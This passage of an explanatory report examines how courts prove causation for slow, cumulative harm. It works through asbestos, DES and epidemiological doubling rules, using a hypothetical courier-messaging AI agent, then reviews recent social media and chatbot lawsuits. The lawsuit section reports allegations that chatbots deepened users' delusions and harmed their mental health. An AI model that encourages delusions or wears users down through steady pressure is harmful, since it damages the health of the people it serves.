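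If a defendant caused only part of a disease, it may have to pay for only part. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan (Hull) Ltd* (Stuart-Smith, 2000), a man with asbestosis, another scarring disease, had worked with asbestos for several employers. About half his exposure came from the defendant, and the Court of Appeal upheld a reduction of a quarter in his damages. Counsel's *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* reports a case in which a patient's sepsis had begun before the hospital's negligence made it worse. The judges held that successive events can each make a material contribution.

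A courier who was already tired from a second job could therefore still have a claim if the messages added to the fatigue. But the courier would have to show that the messages led to extra deliveries, and that the courier rested less as a result. Records of which offers the courier accepted would be good evidence that the messages led to extra deliveries, but weak evidence of lost rest.

### When nobody can tell whose dust it was

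The rule about dust does not fit mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs caused by asbestos. More asbestos makes the cancer more likely but not more severe. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (House of Lords, 2002), the claimants had worked with asbestos for more than one employer, and on the evidence a single fibre was as likely as many to have triggered the disease. If two employers had each supplied half of a worker's exposure, each could argue that the chance it was responsible was only 50%, and the worker would lose against both.

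The judges held that the claimants only had to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk of the disease, which is much easier than proving that the employer contributed to the disease itself. When science cannot supply the missing evidence, the rule resolves the uncertainty against the employers.

The judges then had to decide how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year, so a victim can now recover the whole sum from any one responsible employer. For lung cancer, the courts have kept the proportional approach. In Judiciary UK's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man had breathed in asbestos while working for six employers in turn, and each had to pay in proportion to the risk it had added.

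The case with figures closest to the couriers' is *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Exposure to asbestos at work had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma by about 18%, and the only other source was the general air. Her employer argued that she had to show that the exposure at work had at least doubled her risk. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and held the employer fully liable. The couriers' risk rose by 20%, so they could succeed under this rule. But English judges have treated the rule as an exception for diseases such as mesothelioma, whose victims could otherwise rarely prove a claim. They would probably not extend it to exhaustion, which has dozens of ordinary causes.

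### Two hundred makers of one drug

California courts faced a similar gap in the evidence about diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. DES could cause cancer in daughters exposed before birth, but only after at least ten or twelve years. By then, few could find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills their mothers took. Judith Sindell, who had a bladder tumour removed, was among those who could not.

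Her lawyers relied on an older case in which two hunters had fired towards the same man. Nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so each hunter had to prove that he had not caused the injury or pay. Justice Mosk (1980), writing for a four-to-three majority in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, held that this rule did not fit, because only five makers were before the court on appeal and possibly none of them had supplied the pills. He measured the chance that each maker had supplied them by its share of the market. If a claimant sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each pays damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills.

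A maker with 10% of the market would pay 10% of every claim. Over a thousand similar claims, it would pay about as much as if it had paid in full for the hundred injuries its own pills caused. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that in any single claim, a company could have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the injury. He also objected that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share. Five years later, in *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons*, Mosk and his colleagues decided that a single maker's 10% share was not substantial.

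The rule depends on the products being interchangeable, as DES was, and it settles only which company was responsible. Claimants must still prove that the drug caused the injury. The rule is therefore of limited use to couriers, who usually know who sent a message, but one of Mosk's reasons for it also applies to them. He thought the makers should bear the loss partly because they had helped to make the proof unavailable by selling a drug with such delayed effects. A company that deletes its message logs before exhaustion can appear is more to blame for the missing evidence than the DES makers were.

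### How much exposure is enough

Most American asbestos claims have depended on whether a particular company's product helped cause the disease. A shipyard worker may have spent decades near the products of dozens of companies, and few records show how much dust came from each. Courts commonly ask whether a product was a substantial factor in causing the disease, so they need a way to decide what counts as substantial.

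In *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning Corp.* (1986), a federal appeals court required evidence that the worker had regularly been near a particular company's product over an extended period. Lawyers call this the frequency, regularity and proximity test, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania notes that many courts have accepted it as a threshold. The test favours defendants when records are missing, because the worker has to reconstruct who used which products, and where, decades earlier.

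Ohio's highest court declined to adopt the test in *Horton v. Harwick Chemical Corp* (1995). It noted that Maryland's federal courts had developed the test for shipyards so large that fibres might seem unable to drift from one end to the other, and it preferred to let juries weigh the evidence on drift. Justice Saylor took a middle course for Pennsylvania in *Gregg v. V-J Auto Parts Company* (2007), treating the three factors as a guide to judgment rather than a rigid checklist.

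Some claimants have tried to avoid the problem with an "any exposure" theory. They argue that if the disease results from the total dose, every fibre is part of the cause, and so is every company whose product released one. The reasoning is hard to fault, but it would make a company liable even if its product exposed a worker to dust for only one afternoon in a forty-year career.

In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corp* (2014), a mesothelioma case, the Texas Supreme Court rejected the "any exposure" theory of causation. Timothy Bostic's family sued forty companies over his death and won $11.6 million from Georgia-Pacific, whose drywall compound he had been around as a child and teenager. An appeals court set the award aside, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It held that the family did not have to prove he would have stayed healthy without the compound, but had to prove the compound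 was a substantial factor in his illness, and that their evidence was insufficient. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Any Exposure Causation in Asbestos Litigation* (2014), written from the defence side, explains that the family had no epidemiological evidence that such exposure would double the risk of mesothelioma. It adds that even a doubling might not be enough if the victim's other exposures had multiplied the risk by 10,000.

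Justice Lehrmann dissented. According to the Washington Examiner's *Texas SC rejects ‘every exposure’ theory in asbestos case*, Lehrmann agreed that proof of any exposure at all is not enough but thought nobody in the case had argued otherwise. California's rule is easier on claimants. According to a summary of the Texas Supreme Court decision, a claimant in California may show that a product was a substantial factor in adding to the total dose and so to the risk.

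The courier agent would easily pass the *Lohrmann* test because it sends 12 messages a shift straight to the courier's phone. An agent that sent three messages in a year would rightly fail. Couriers could also use the company's logs to answer the questions about exposure that asbestos workers seldom could, provided that the company keeps the logs and lets the couriers see them.

### Whether it can cause harm, and whether it did

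General causation is whether something can cause a kind of harm at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's harm. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for American judges to the scientific evidence on both. Its toxicology chapter, *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025), compares general causation to hazard identification, the first step of a regulator's risk assessment. For specific causation, the chapter emphasises the size of the dose and also considers the baseline, which is how likely the disease would have been without the exposure.

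For a few diseases, proving that someone has the disease nearly proves what caused it. The manual's epidemiology chapter calls these signature diseases and gives asbestosis as an example, because only asbestos causes it. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a post on the defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman's blog, points out that a doctor may still mistake another kind of scarring for asbestosis. Exhaustion, at the other extreme, has no single distinctive cause, and five out of six of the exhausted couriers would be exhausted even without the agent.

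When a disease has no signature, courts often turn to the relative risk, which is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. The share of exposed cases that are in excess of the baseline, or attributable share, is

(RR − 1) / RR

where RR is the relative risk. The share is above 50% only if the relative risk is above 2, and some courts have concluded that an exposure which more than doubles the risk is probably the cause of an exposed person's disease. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, set out this reasoning in the manual's third edition, together with reasons to be careful with it. The Texas court in *Bostic* drew on an earlier decision of its own that allowed reliable studies showing more than a doubling of risk to support a claim when direct proof was lacking.

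Collier, Sekhon and Stark (2012), in *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, examine the rule through claims that a vaccine had caused a paralysing nerve disorder. They find a definite threshold appealing but conclude that a relative risk falls well short of proving what caused one person's illness, because the studies behind it may be biased and the claimant may differ from the people studied.

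### The couriers' claims

With the messages, 1,200 of the 10,000 couriers become exhausted in a quarter, compared with an expected 1,000. The relative risk is 0.12/0.10, or 1.2, and the attributable share is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If the comparison is sound, the agent exhausts 200 extra people every quarter. Yet each of the 1,200 would lose in court with only these figures, because the chance that the messages caused that person's exhaustion would appear to be only about 17%.

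The agent would have to raise the rate above 20% to pass the threshold. The company could exhaust up to 1,000 extra couriers every quarter and still defeat every claim that relied only on the figures.

More detail about who is at risk could help some couriers. If the whole rise falls on the 2,000 new hires, as in the earlier trial example, their rate goes from 10% to 20%. Of their 400 cases, 200 are excess, which is exactly 50% and so still not "more likely than not". The other 800 exhausted couriers would then have no claim. A new hire with personal evidence, such as a record of accepting far more extra jobs than other new hires, might get past 50%.

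### Why the attributable share is not the probability of causation

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that courts misread the attributable share. It measures how many more cases occurred than would have without the exposure, but the probability of causation depends on how many cases the exposure helped cause, which can be many more.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a model that helps to explain the difference. In this model, a disease occurs when a complete set of component causes comes together, and different sets can produce the same disease. A courier's exhaustion might come from a second job, a hot month and the agent's messages, or from a second job, a hot month and a new baby. Suppose the first set is complete in week 5 of the quarter, and without the messages the second would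 have been complete in week 9. The messages caused the exhaustion that began in week 5. But the courier would have become one of the quarter's cases anyway, so the case does not add to the excess.

Suppose the messages hastened exhaustion in this way for 500 of the 1,000 couriers who would have become exhausted anyway. The messages would then have helped cause 700 of the 1,200 cases, or 58%, but the relative risk would still be 1.2. The quarterly totals would be the same if the messages had hastened exhaustion for none of the 1,000 or for all of them. So the probability that the messages contributed to an average exhausted courier's condition could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

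The messages may also protect some couriers. If the extra income let 100 of them avoid exhaustion by giving up a second job, the messages must have exhausted 300 others to produce a net rise of 200. So if the comparison is sound, the chance that the messages caused the exhaustion is at least 17% for the average exhausted courier, though it may be well below that for some individuals.

Green and colleagues recognised the problem of hastened disease. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate relative risks for separate periods after the first exposure. In another post on Tortini, Schachtman calls Greenland's objections speculative and lists scientists who have endorsed the doubling rule. The reply about timing has some merit. If the company recorded the week in which each courier became exhausted, it could see whether cases came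 earlier in depots with the agent. That would show how much the messages hastened exhaustion on average, but not which couriers became exhausted sooner because of them.

The objection does not win the couriers' case either, because they have the burden of proof, and a probability of causation somewhere between 17% and 100% does not meet it. But it does mean that an expert witness for the company could not properly testify that there is only a 17% chance that the messages caused a courier's exhaustion. Even if a courier proved that the messages had brought exhaustion forward by four weeks, the damages might cover only those four weeks.

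### Changing a product without identifying its victims

Suppose each case of exhaustion costs a courier £3,000 in lost work. Ignoring hastening for simplicity, the agent then does £600,000 of damage a quarter. The table compares three rules for who should receive compensation.

| Rule | Couriers who receive money | Amount each receives | Total the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exposure must more than double the risk | None | £0 | £0 |
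| Payment in proportion to the attributable share | All 1,200 | £500 | £600,000 |
| Full payment from anyone who materially increased the risk | All 1,200 | £3,000 | £3.6 million |

Only the proportional rule makes the company pay for the damage it does. But the 200 couriers whom the agent exhausted receive only a sixth of their loss, and 1,000 others receive money for losses the agent did not cause. No rule can divide the money more accurately without evidence of which couriers the agent exhausted.

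A decision about the product doesn't need that evidence. If a cap on messages would prevent 200 cases a quarter, there is no need to know which couriers those cases would have been. Regulators of toxic chemicals already work this way. Eaton and colleagues note that the risks regulators treat as acceptable, for example between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, are usually far too small to detect in a study of human populations, let alone trace to a victim. The couriers' extra risk is 1 in 50 every quarter. Exhaustion is milder than cancer, so the same limits need not apply, but the risk is clearly large enough to regulate.

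Proof about the population is therefore often enough to justify changing an agent, even when it is not enough to compensate a person. An evaluator should say whether a finding supports the change or the compensation. The finding must still come from a sound comparison. Couriers who want the extra income would lose some of it under a cap, which is a reason to try an opt-out or fewer messages before banning the agent.

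### When need looks like harm

The couriers' relative risk of 1.2 means little if the exposed and unexposed groups differed from the start. They often do, because people who need a product are more likely both to use it and to fare badly. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, since the illness that leads a patient to take a drug can also cause the outcome that researchers blame on the drug. For products that nobody prescribes, confounding by need is a plainer name.

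Suppose the messages are harmless, the delivery company lets couriers switch them off, and half the couriers are short of money. Couriers who are short of money mostly leave the messages on, and they also tend to have second jobs.

| | Messages on | Messages off |
|---|---|---|
| Short of money | 640 of 4,000 exhausted (16%) | 160 of 1,000 exhausted (16%) |
| Not short of money | 40 of 1,000 exhausted (4%) | 160 of 4,000 exhausted (4%) |
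| All couriers | 680 of 5,000 exhausted (13.6%) | 320 of 5,000 exhausted (6.4%) |

The relative risk for all couriers is 2.1, so a harmless agent would meet the doubling test, and an exhausted courier who had kept the messages on would seem to have a 53% chance of having been harmed by it. Comparing couriers in similar financial positions corrects this error, but only if the company knows who is short of money. A harmful agent may also seem safe if tired couriers are the ones who mute the messages, because those who still receive them will look healthier.

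Current litigation over the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) involves the same difficulty. Families claim that its use in pregnancy caused autism and attention deficit disorders. Pregnant women take it for fever or pain, which might themselves affect a child, and both sides called geneticists to argue about whether the studies should have allowed for inherited risk. Tortini's *Acetaminophen Part 5* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a federal appeals court revived the testimony of three of the families' experts, whom the trial judge had excluded. The court did not decide whether the drug causes either condition, and it described any causal link as "quite uncertain".

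One of those experts had relied on considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed in 1965. The version in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Causality Assessment and Ethics in Epidemiological Research* includes the strength of an association, its consistency across studies, its timing, and whether more exposure brings more disease. Schachtman, who writes the blog and strongly opposes the ruling, rightly notes that Hill offered the list for associations that were already "perfectly clear-cut" and unlikely to be due to chance. Working through the list does not remove confounding. The association in the table above is strong, and a dozen other companies could reproduce it, but it could still be confounded.

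### What each kind of evidence adds

Random assignment deals with differences in need directly, because it spreads couriers who are short of money about evenly across both groups, even if the company can't identify them. Researchers can rarely use it to study a suspected poison. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that, for ethical reasons, most epidemiology can only observe people's exposure. But a company that controls an agent's settings can often assign them at random, within the ethical limits on testing for harm.

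A randomised trial may settle whether the messages exhaust couriers in general without making it easier for any one courier to prove that they caused his or her exhaustion. If the company randomly assigned the messages to half its depots, it might find exhaustion in 12% of couriers at those depots and 10% at the others. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would then run from about 1.02 to 1.40, allowing for the similarity of couriers at the same depot. That would be reasonable evidence that the messages exhaust people, and much stronger evidence that they do not double the risk.

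Testing several levels of exposure shows how much a remedy would help. The company could assign depots to 0, 6 or 12 messages a shift. Rates of 10%, 11% and 12% would suggest that the harm adds up and that removing any message helps, while 10%, 10% and 12% would suggest a threshold above six. Toxicologists use "dose" for strength and duration together, so a full test would also vary how insistent the messages are. Harm need not rise with exposure. In the chatbot trial, attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness. Without random assignment, a neat dose-response pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because confounding by need can also produce one.

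Timing can rule out some causes. If a courier was already exhausted before the agent's first message, the agent did not cause the exhaustion, though its later messages may have made it worse. Timing can also help to distinguish the agent's effects from those of the weather or a change in demand. If the company starts the agent in different depots in different months, and exhaustion rises about three months after each start, a hot summer probably did not cause the rise. A pay cut introduced at every depot at the same time as the agent could still have caused it.

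Withdrawal is the only one of these tests that can provide much evidence about a single person. The company could turn a willing courier's messages on or off each fortnight, in random order, and record the courier's sleep and hours. If the courier slept worse in most of the fortnights with messages, that would be direct evidence about this courier, which a relative risk cannot provide. The method works only for effects that appear and fade within a fortnight or so. It could detect a few nights of lost sleep, but not exhaustion that takes three months to build up or a habit that continues after the messages stop. The company would also be resuming messages that it suspects have harmed the courier.

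## What happened when these rules met social media and chatbots?

American courts have begun to apply these rules to products that are more like the courier agent than asbestos is. School districts, states and young users have sued social media companies over harm from years of use rather than from any single post or notification. Most of the leading cases have settled, so judges and juries have answered only some of the legal questions. Suits over long conversations with chatbots are newer, and courts have resolved even less in them.

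### A school district's case

Breathitt County School District, in rural Kentucky, sued Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google (YouTube), ByteDance (TikTok) and Snap (Snapchat). It argued that the companies had designed their platforms to foster compulsive use, that pupils' health and behaviour had suffered, and that its schools had spent money and staff time dealing with the consequences. It sued for negligence and public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. More than 1,600 districts have filed similar complaints, according to *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026). Breathitt's case was a bellwether, a test case whose result helps the parties estimate what the other cases are worth.

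The companies asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 9 February 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). At that stage, a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the party that wants a trial. She therefore found that a jury could reasonably side with the district, but did not rule that the platforms had harmed anyone.

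Two laws had already narrowed the case. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that other people supply, and the First Amendment protects the companies' own speech. In an earlier ruling, the judge had applied these laws to each of the platforms' features to decide which could support a claim.

| The district could sue over | The district could not sue over |
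|---|---|
| Weak checks on users' ages | Feeds with no beginning or end |
| Weak parental controls and notifications to parents | Algorithms that promote addictive engagement |
| No opt-in limits on the length and frequency of sessions | No default limits on the length and frequency of sessions |
| Obstacles to deleting or deactivating an account | No blocks during school hours or late at night |
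| | Notifications timed and clustered to promote addiction |

(Some claims about photo filters and the reporting of child abuse material also survived, but the district did not base its damages on them.)

Most of the features in the right-hand column determine how much people use a platform if they do nothing to limit their use, while most of those in the left-hand column concern ways to limit it. The distinction between opt-in and default limits is the most awkward, because the evidence included Meta's projections that more than 99% of teenage Instagram users would not use its time-limiting feature. The district could complain only about the absence of opt-in limits, and those might therefore have changed very little.

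The same distinction would matter to the couriers. Suppose the delivery company offered a mute button that fully protected anyone who used it, and that those who used it would otherwise face the same risk as the rest. If 1% of couriers switched it on, the 200 extra cases of exhaustion a quarter would fall to 198. If the company muted the messages by default and 90% of couriers left them muted, the number would fall to 20.

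Section 230 would probably not help the delivery company, because it covers only information that someone else provides, and the company's own agent writes the messages. The company could still argue that the messages are protected speech.

### When did the district know?

Kentucky allows one year to sue for negligence and five for public nuisance. The companies said the injury had begun in the 2015–16 school year, but the district did not sue until 2023. They pointed out that the district had installed software to filter out social media in 2016, and that its superintendent had spent about a fifth of his working time on social media concerns in 2017.

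The judge applied Kentucky's discovery rule rather than treating the companies' conduct as a continuing violation. In her view, the filter and the superintendent's hours showed that the district knew about trouble with the content on the platforms, but not that it knew about defects in their design. The companies had the burden of proof, and she found that they had offered no evidence that the district knew, or could have known, of those defects.

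This reasoning is generous to the district. A teacher who saw an eleven-year-old on Instagram could tell that its age checks were weak, and anyone who tried to delete an account would have met the obstacles. The limitation period may also never start in practice, if claimants learn how a product works only when a lawsuit forces the company to hand over its documents. But the judge was right that knowing about a harm is different from knowing its cause. A courier may realise within a week that the messages are tiring and not learn for years that the company set the agent to maximise extra jobs.

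### One cause among several

Kentucky uses the substantial factor test for causation, under which the defendant's conduct need not be the only cause of the harm or even the main one. The companies objected that much of the district's evidence concerned smartphones or social media in general, not any particular platform.

The judge thought a jury could fill the gap by inference. The district had evidence that each platform's defects fostered compulsive use, that Breathitt pupils used every one of the platforms, and that these were the five most popular with teenagers. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a woman said she had been exposed to fragrances more than 16,000 times in about 18 months. That claim failed because she could not identify most of the products. The Breathitt jury would have known whose platforms the pupils used, and the judge left them to divide the blame.

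The next step was to link particular defects to the harm. In a 2021 survey, 19% of Breathitt's sixth-graders said they checked social media every couple of minutes. The judge held that a jury could infer that proper age checks would have kept children under 13 off the platforms, and that better parental controls and time limits would have reduced use among older children.

A researcher would want much more evidence, because none of what the judge described compares Breathitt with similar schools whose pupils had better controls, or estimates how distracted the pupils would have been by games and other apps. Most of the damages rested on a survey that asked teachers how many minutes of a typical day they had lost to "social media", going back to 2014. Few people can remember that accurately. The judge ruled that the survey's wording affected how much weight a jury should give it, not whether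 the jury could hear it. She also did not require the district to separate the effects of the features it could sue over from the effects of the others.

The district valued its lost staff time at $2.2 million to $3.0 million, and put its direct costs at about $64,500 for phone storage, monitoring software, educational programmes and property damage. It also wanted the companies to fund a 15-year plan to address the effects on its schools. The judge ruled that the district could not seek the cost of that plan both as damages and as a court-ordered remedy. But she left open the possibility of an injunction, because money for the lasting effects of past conduct does not stop a continuing nuisance. The UK Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Jalla*.

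The judge also let the district claim that the companies should have warned it. The companies replied that no evidence showed a warning would have helped, and that the district still used social media to reach parents. Kentucky law presumes that people heed warnings unless the defendant proves otherwise, and the judge noted that the district could have restricted phones years earlier. Because this claim depends on a company's own knowledge of a specific risk, not on its role as a publisher, it may apply to some features that Section 230 otherwise protects.

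### How the case ended

No jury tested these inferences, because the district settled on 15 May 2026, before the trial due in June. Boninger reports that Meta agreed to pay $9 million, Snap and ByteDance $8 million each, and Google $2.01 million. The total of about $27 million is more than the district's annual budget.

Boninger obtained the Google agreement through a public records request and criticises it for releasing the company from future claims over pupils' use of its products, including its Gemini AI for schools. Such a release is especially risky when a harm builds slowly, because the district gives up claims for injuries that may not have appeared yet. The next bellwether trial, in a case brought by the school district in Tucson, Arizona, is due in February 2027. YouTube may not take part, since Bloomberg News reported in November that the company had agreed in principle to pay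 the districts about $3 billion.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A jury in a California state court reached a verdict in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had made her addicted and damaged her mental health. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, but both settled before the trial, according to Tech Brew's *What will social media look like in the future?* (2026).

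On 25 March 2026 the jurors answered seven questions about Meta, set out in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026):

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when minors used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
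5. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have warned them or explained how to use the platform safely?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions, and also found YouTube negligent. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. On a separate form, they found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which K.G.M. had to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

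State and federal courts differed on which claims Section 230 bars. The state case in Los Angeles included claims over infinite scrolling and autoplay, whereas the federal judge, Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled out claims over endless feeds. The state court reasoned that endless scroll affects how people interact with a platform whatever content they see, according to a passage quoted by LexBlog. AEI, a think tank critical of the verdict, says jurors were told that they could hold the companies liable only for harm from the platforms' design or operation.

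According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the companies argued that K.G.M. had kept watching because of the content, not the "scroll mechanism", and that no warning would have changed her behaviour. The first argument is partly right. The content was a necessary cause, because an endless feed of videos that nobody wanted to see would hold nobody's attention. But a harm can have two necessary causes. If K.G.M. would have stopped much sooner had the feed ended, the design was also a cause.

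Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She again rejected the Section 230 defence, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She also found the evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor, as the plaintiff's lawyers quote her ruling in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). At this stage a judge decides only whether the jury could reasonably have reached its conclusion, not whether it was correct.

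Meta and YouTube appealed in July. A second Los Angeles trial did not get past jury selection. Meta settled on 30 October, and three days later Snap, the last remaining defendant, reached what Law360 calls 11th-hour deals with two plaintiffs.

### Does the science support the verdict?

In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that social media does not appear to be inherently harmful to children, though a small group has serious problems with it. He quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who says researchers disagree about whether compulsive use is an addiction. Much of the evidence is self-reported, and some findings have not been replicated. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious impairment, but not for the great majority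 of users.

Other critics object to the standard of proof. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues that plaintiffs should have to prove that the flawed design directly caused the harm.

The plaintiffs answer that the law does not require a single cause. An academic commentary from American University (2026) agrees that a product need only be a major contributing factor, and says this weakens the defence that teenage mental health is complicated. The school districts likewise argued, in *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), that they did not have to rule out every other cause. The dispute over the word "addiction" also matters less than it may seem, because the jurors had to decide whether Instagram's design had harmed one person, and none of the seven questions put to them used the word.

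Weak average effects are compatible with serious harm to a small group. If a platform lowered the well-being of 1% of its users by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little for any of the chatbot trials to have detected. Nesi's small group could therefore exist, and K.G.M. could belong to it.

The critics have a stronger case when they question how anyone could know that the product caused the harm. A young person who is already anxious may use Instagram more as a result, a problem called confounding by need. No experiment can show how K.G.M. would have fared with a different Instagram. The verdict is good evidence that a jury will accept a claim of slow harm from a product's design, but it adds little to the scientific evidence that such harm occurs.

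### The states' case against Meta

Twenty-nine states jointly sued Meta for unfair design, deception and breaches of children's privacy law. They did not have to prove what had happened to any one child, so their case was closer to one an evaluator would build from population evidence. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also oversaw this case, sent most of it to trial on 29 June 2026 in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

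Meta argued that its executives could not have lied when they denied that its platforms were addictive, because the standard diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction. The judge was not persuaded, because one of the manuals dates from 2013 and an ordinary listener could have understood the denials to mean that Meta had not designed its platforms to make teenagers use them compulsively. She also said she would consider each alleged misstatement in the context of the whole alleged scheme rather than in isolation.

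Meta also argued that limitation periods had expired, but only for a few statements and under some states' laws. It did not explain which statements were too old, and the parties had agreed in 2021 and again in 2023 to pause the limitation periods. The judge therefore declined to rule for Meta on that ground.

The trial began in August and ended in its second week. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), published the same day, put the figure at up to $18 billion. The terms listed in WDRB's *Kentucky, Indiana AGs announce $17B settlement with Meta* include a two-hour daily limit on Instagram and night-time blocks for teenagers. Breathitt could not have based a claim on the lack of such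 blocks, so a settlement can change features that a court might not.

New Mexico had already won its own case against Meta in March, when a jury found thousands of separate violations, for a total penalty of $375 million. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, the Associated Press reported. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, which addresses their total exposure rather than the separate violations the jury had counted.

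### Suits over chatbots

The litigation over chatbots is at an earlier stage, and the claims below are allegations. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share lawyers, that their complaints contain long identical passages, and that many of the accusations resemble those against Meta. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints the same week. Three came from Tech Justice Law (2026), which accuses OpenAI of negligence and of harming users' mental health.

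In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions because it lacked safeguards, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. OpenAI's defences vary with the case. In a Florida suit over a user's violent crime, it argued that it could not have known the user's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. In an earlier suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, it answered in November 2025 that the user's difficulties had begun years before he used ChatGPT and that he had broken its terms of use. The first of those answers concerns the user's baseline, and the plaintiffs will need evidence to rebut it.

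Families brought similar suits against Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of one case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the conversations had caused the harm.

None of the chatbot suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether months of conversation caused an injury, or on when the limitation period starts. Future rulings may not settle the harder question raised by the courier agent, which is whether a long series of acceptable replies can be a wrong. Many of the complaints cite replies that a grader would mark as bad on their own, such as encouragement of a delusion, and a court could decide those cases on the worst replies alone.

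Section 230 is less likely to block chatbot plaintiffs than school districts, because a chatbot, like the courier agent, writes its own messages. Chatbot plaintiffs may also have a complete record of the conversations, which gives dose and exposure far more precisely than a teacher's memory of 2014.

### Evidence that only the companies had

Internal documents were most useful for proving what the companies knew. In the states' case, a Meta employee had written that "some of our users are addicted to our products". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, agreed under oath that the company knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. Such statements are directly relevant to the third and fourth questions in the Los Angeles verdict form. They are weaker evidence of causation, because an employee's opinion may rest on the same uncertain surveys that outside researchers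 use.

An internal presentation from 2023 shows both the value and the limits of such surveys. Of the Instagram teenagers surveyed, 56% said they had difficulty managing their time on social media. Without a comparison group, that figure cannot show how much of the difficulty Instagram's design caused. But teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. A study of current users would therefore miss some of the people who had fared worst, just as a survey of couriers would miss those who had quit.

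Usage logs can measure exposure in detail. Meta's records showed that millions of teenagers used its platforms between midnight and four in the morning each week. But logs alone are not enough to isolate the effect of a feature that every user has. The school district could not say how much harm came from weak parental controls and how much from endless feeds. Nobody else could either, unless the companies had varied one and kept the other the same.

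The companies could have run experiments on features that limit use. The district presented evidence that Meta chose not to launch a time-management feature that would be on by default, because it expected to lose growth and engagement. ByteDance offered a "forced rest" feature on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but not in the United States. Giving that feature to a random half of American users would have shown its effects much more clearly than comparing Chinese and American teenagers, whose lives differ in so many other ways.

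Meta ran at least one experiment of this kind, according to the school districts' filings, which Reuters reported on in November 2025. The filings say that people who gave up Facebook for a week in a 2020 study felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta then ended the project. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed, which may be true, since people who know they have given something up may expect to feel better. But a company with Meta's resources could have run a better study. An evaluator should ask the delivery company which tests it stopped or decided not to run, as well as which ones it finished.

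## What should a threat model for steady pressure contain?

Anyone testing a product for slow harm first has to decide what to look for. They usually start with a threat model, which is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, how, to whom, and under what conditions.

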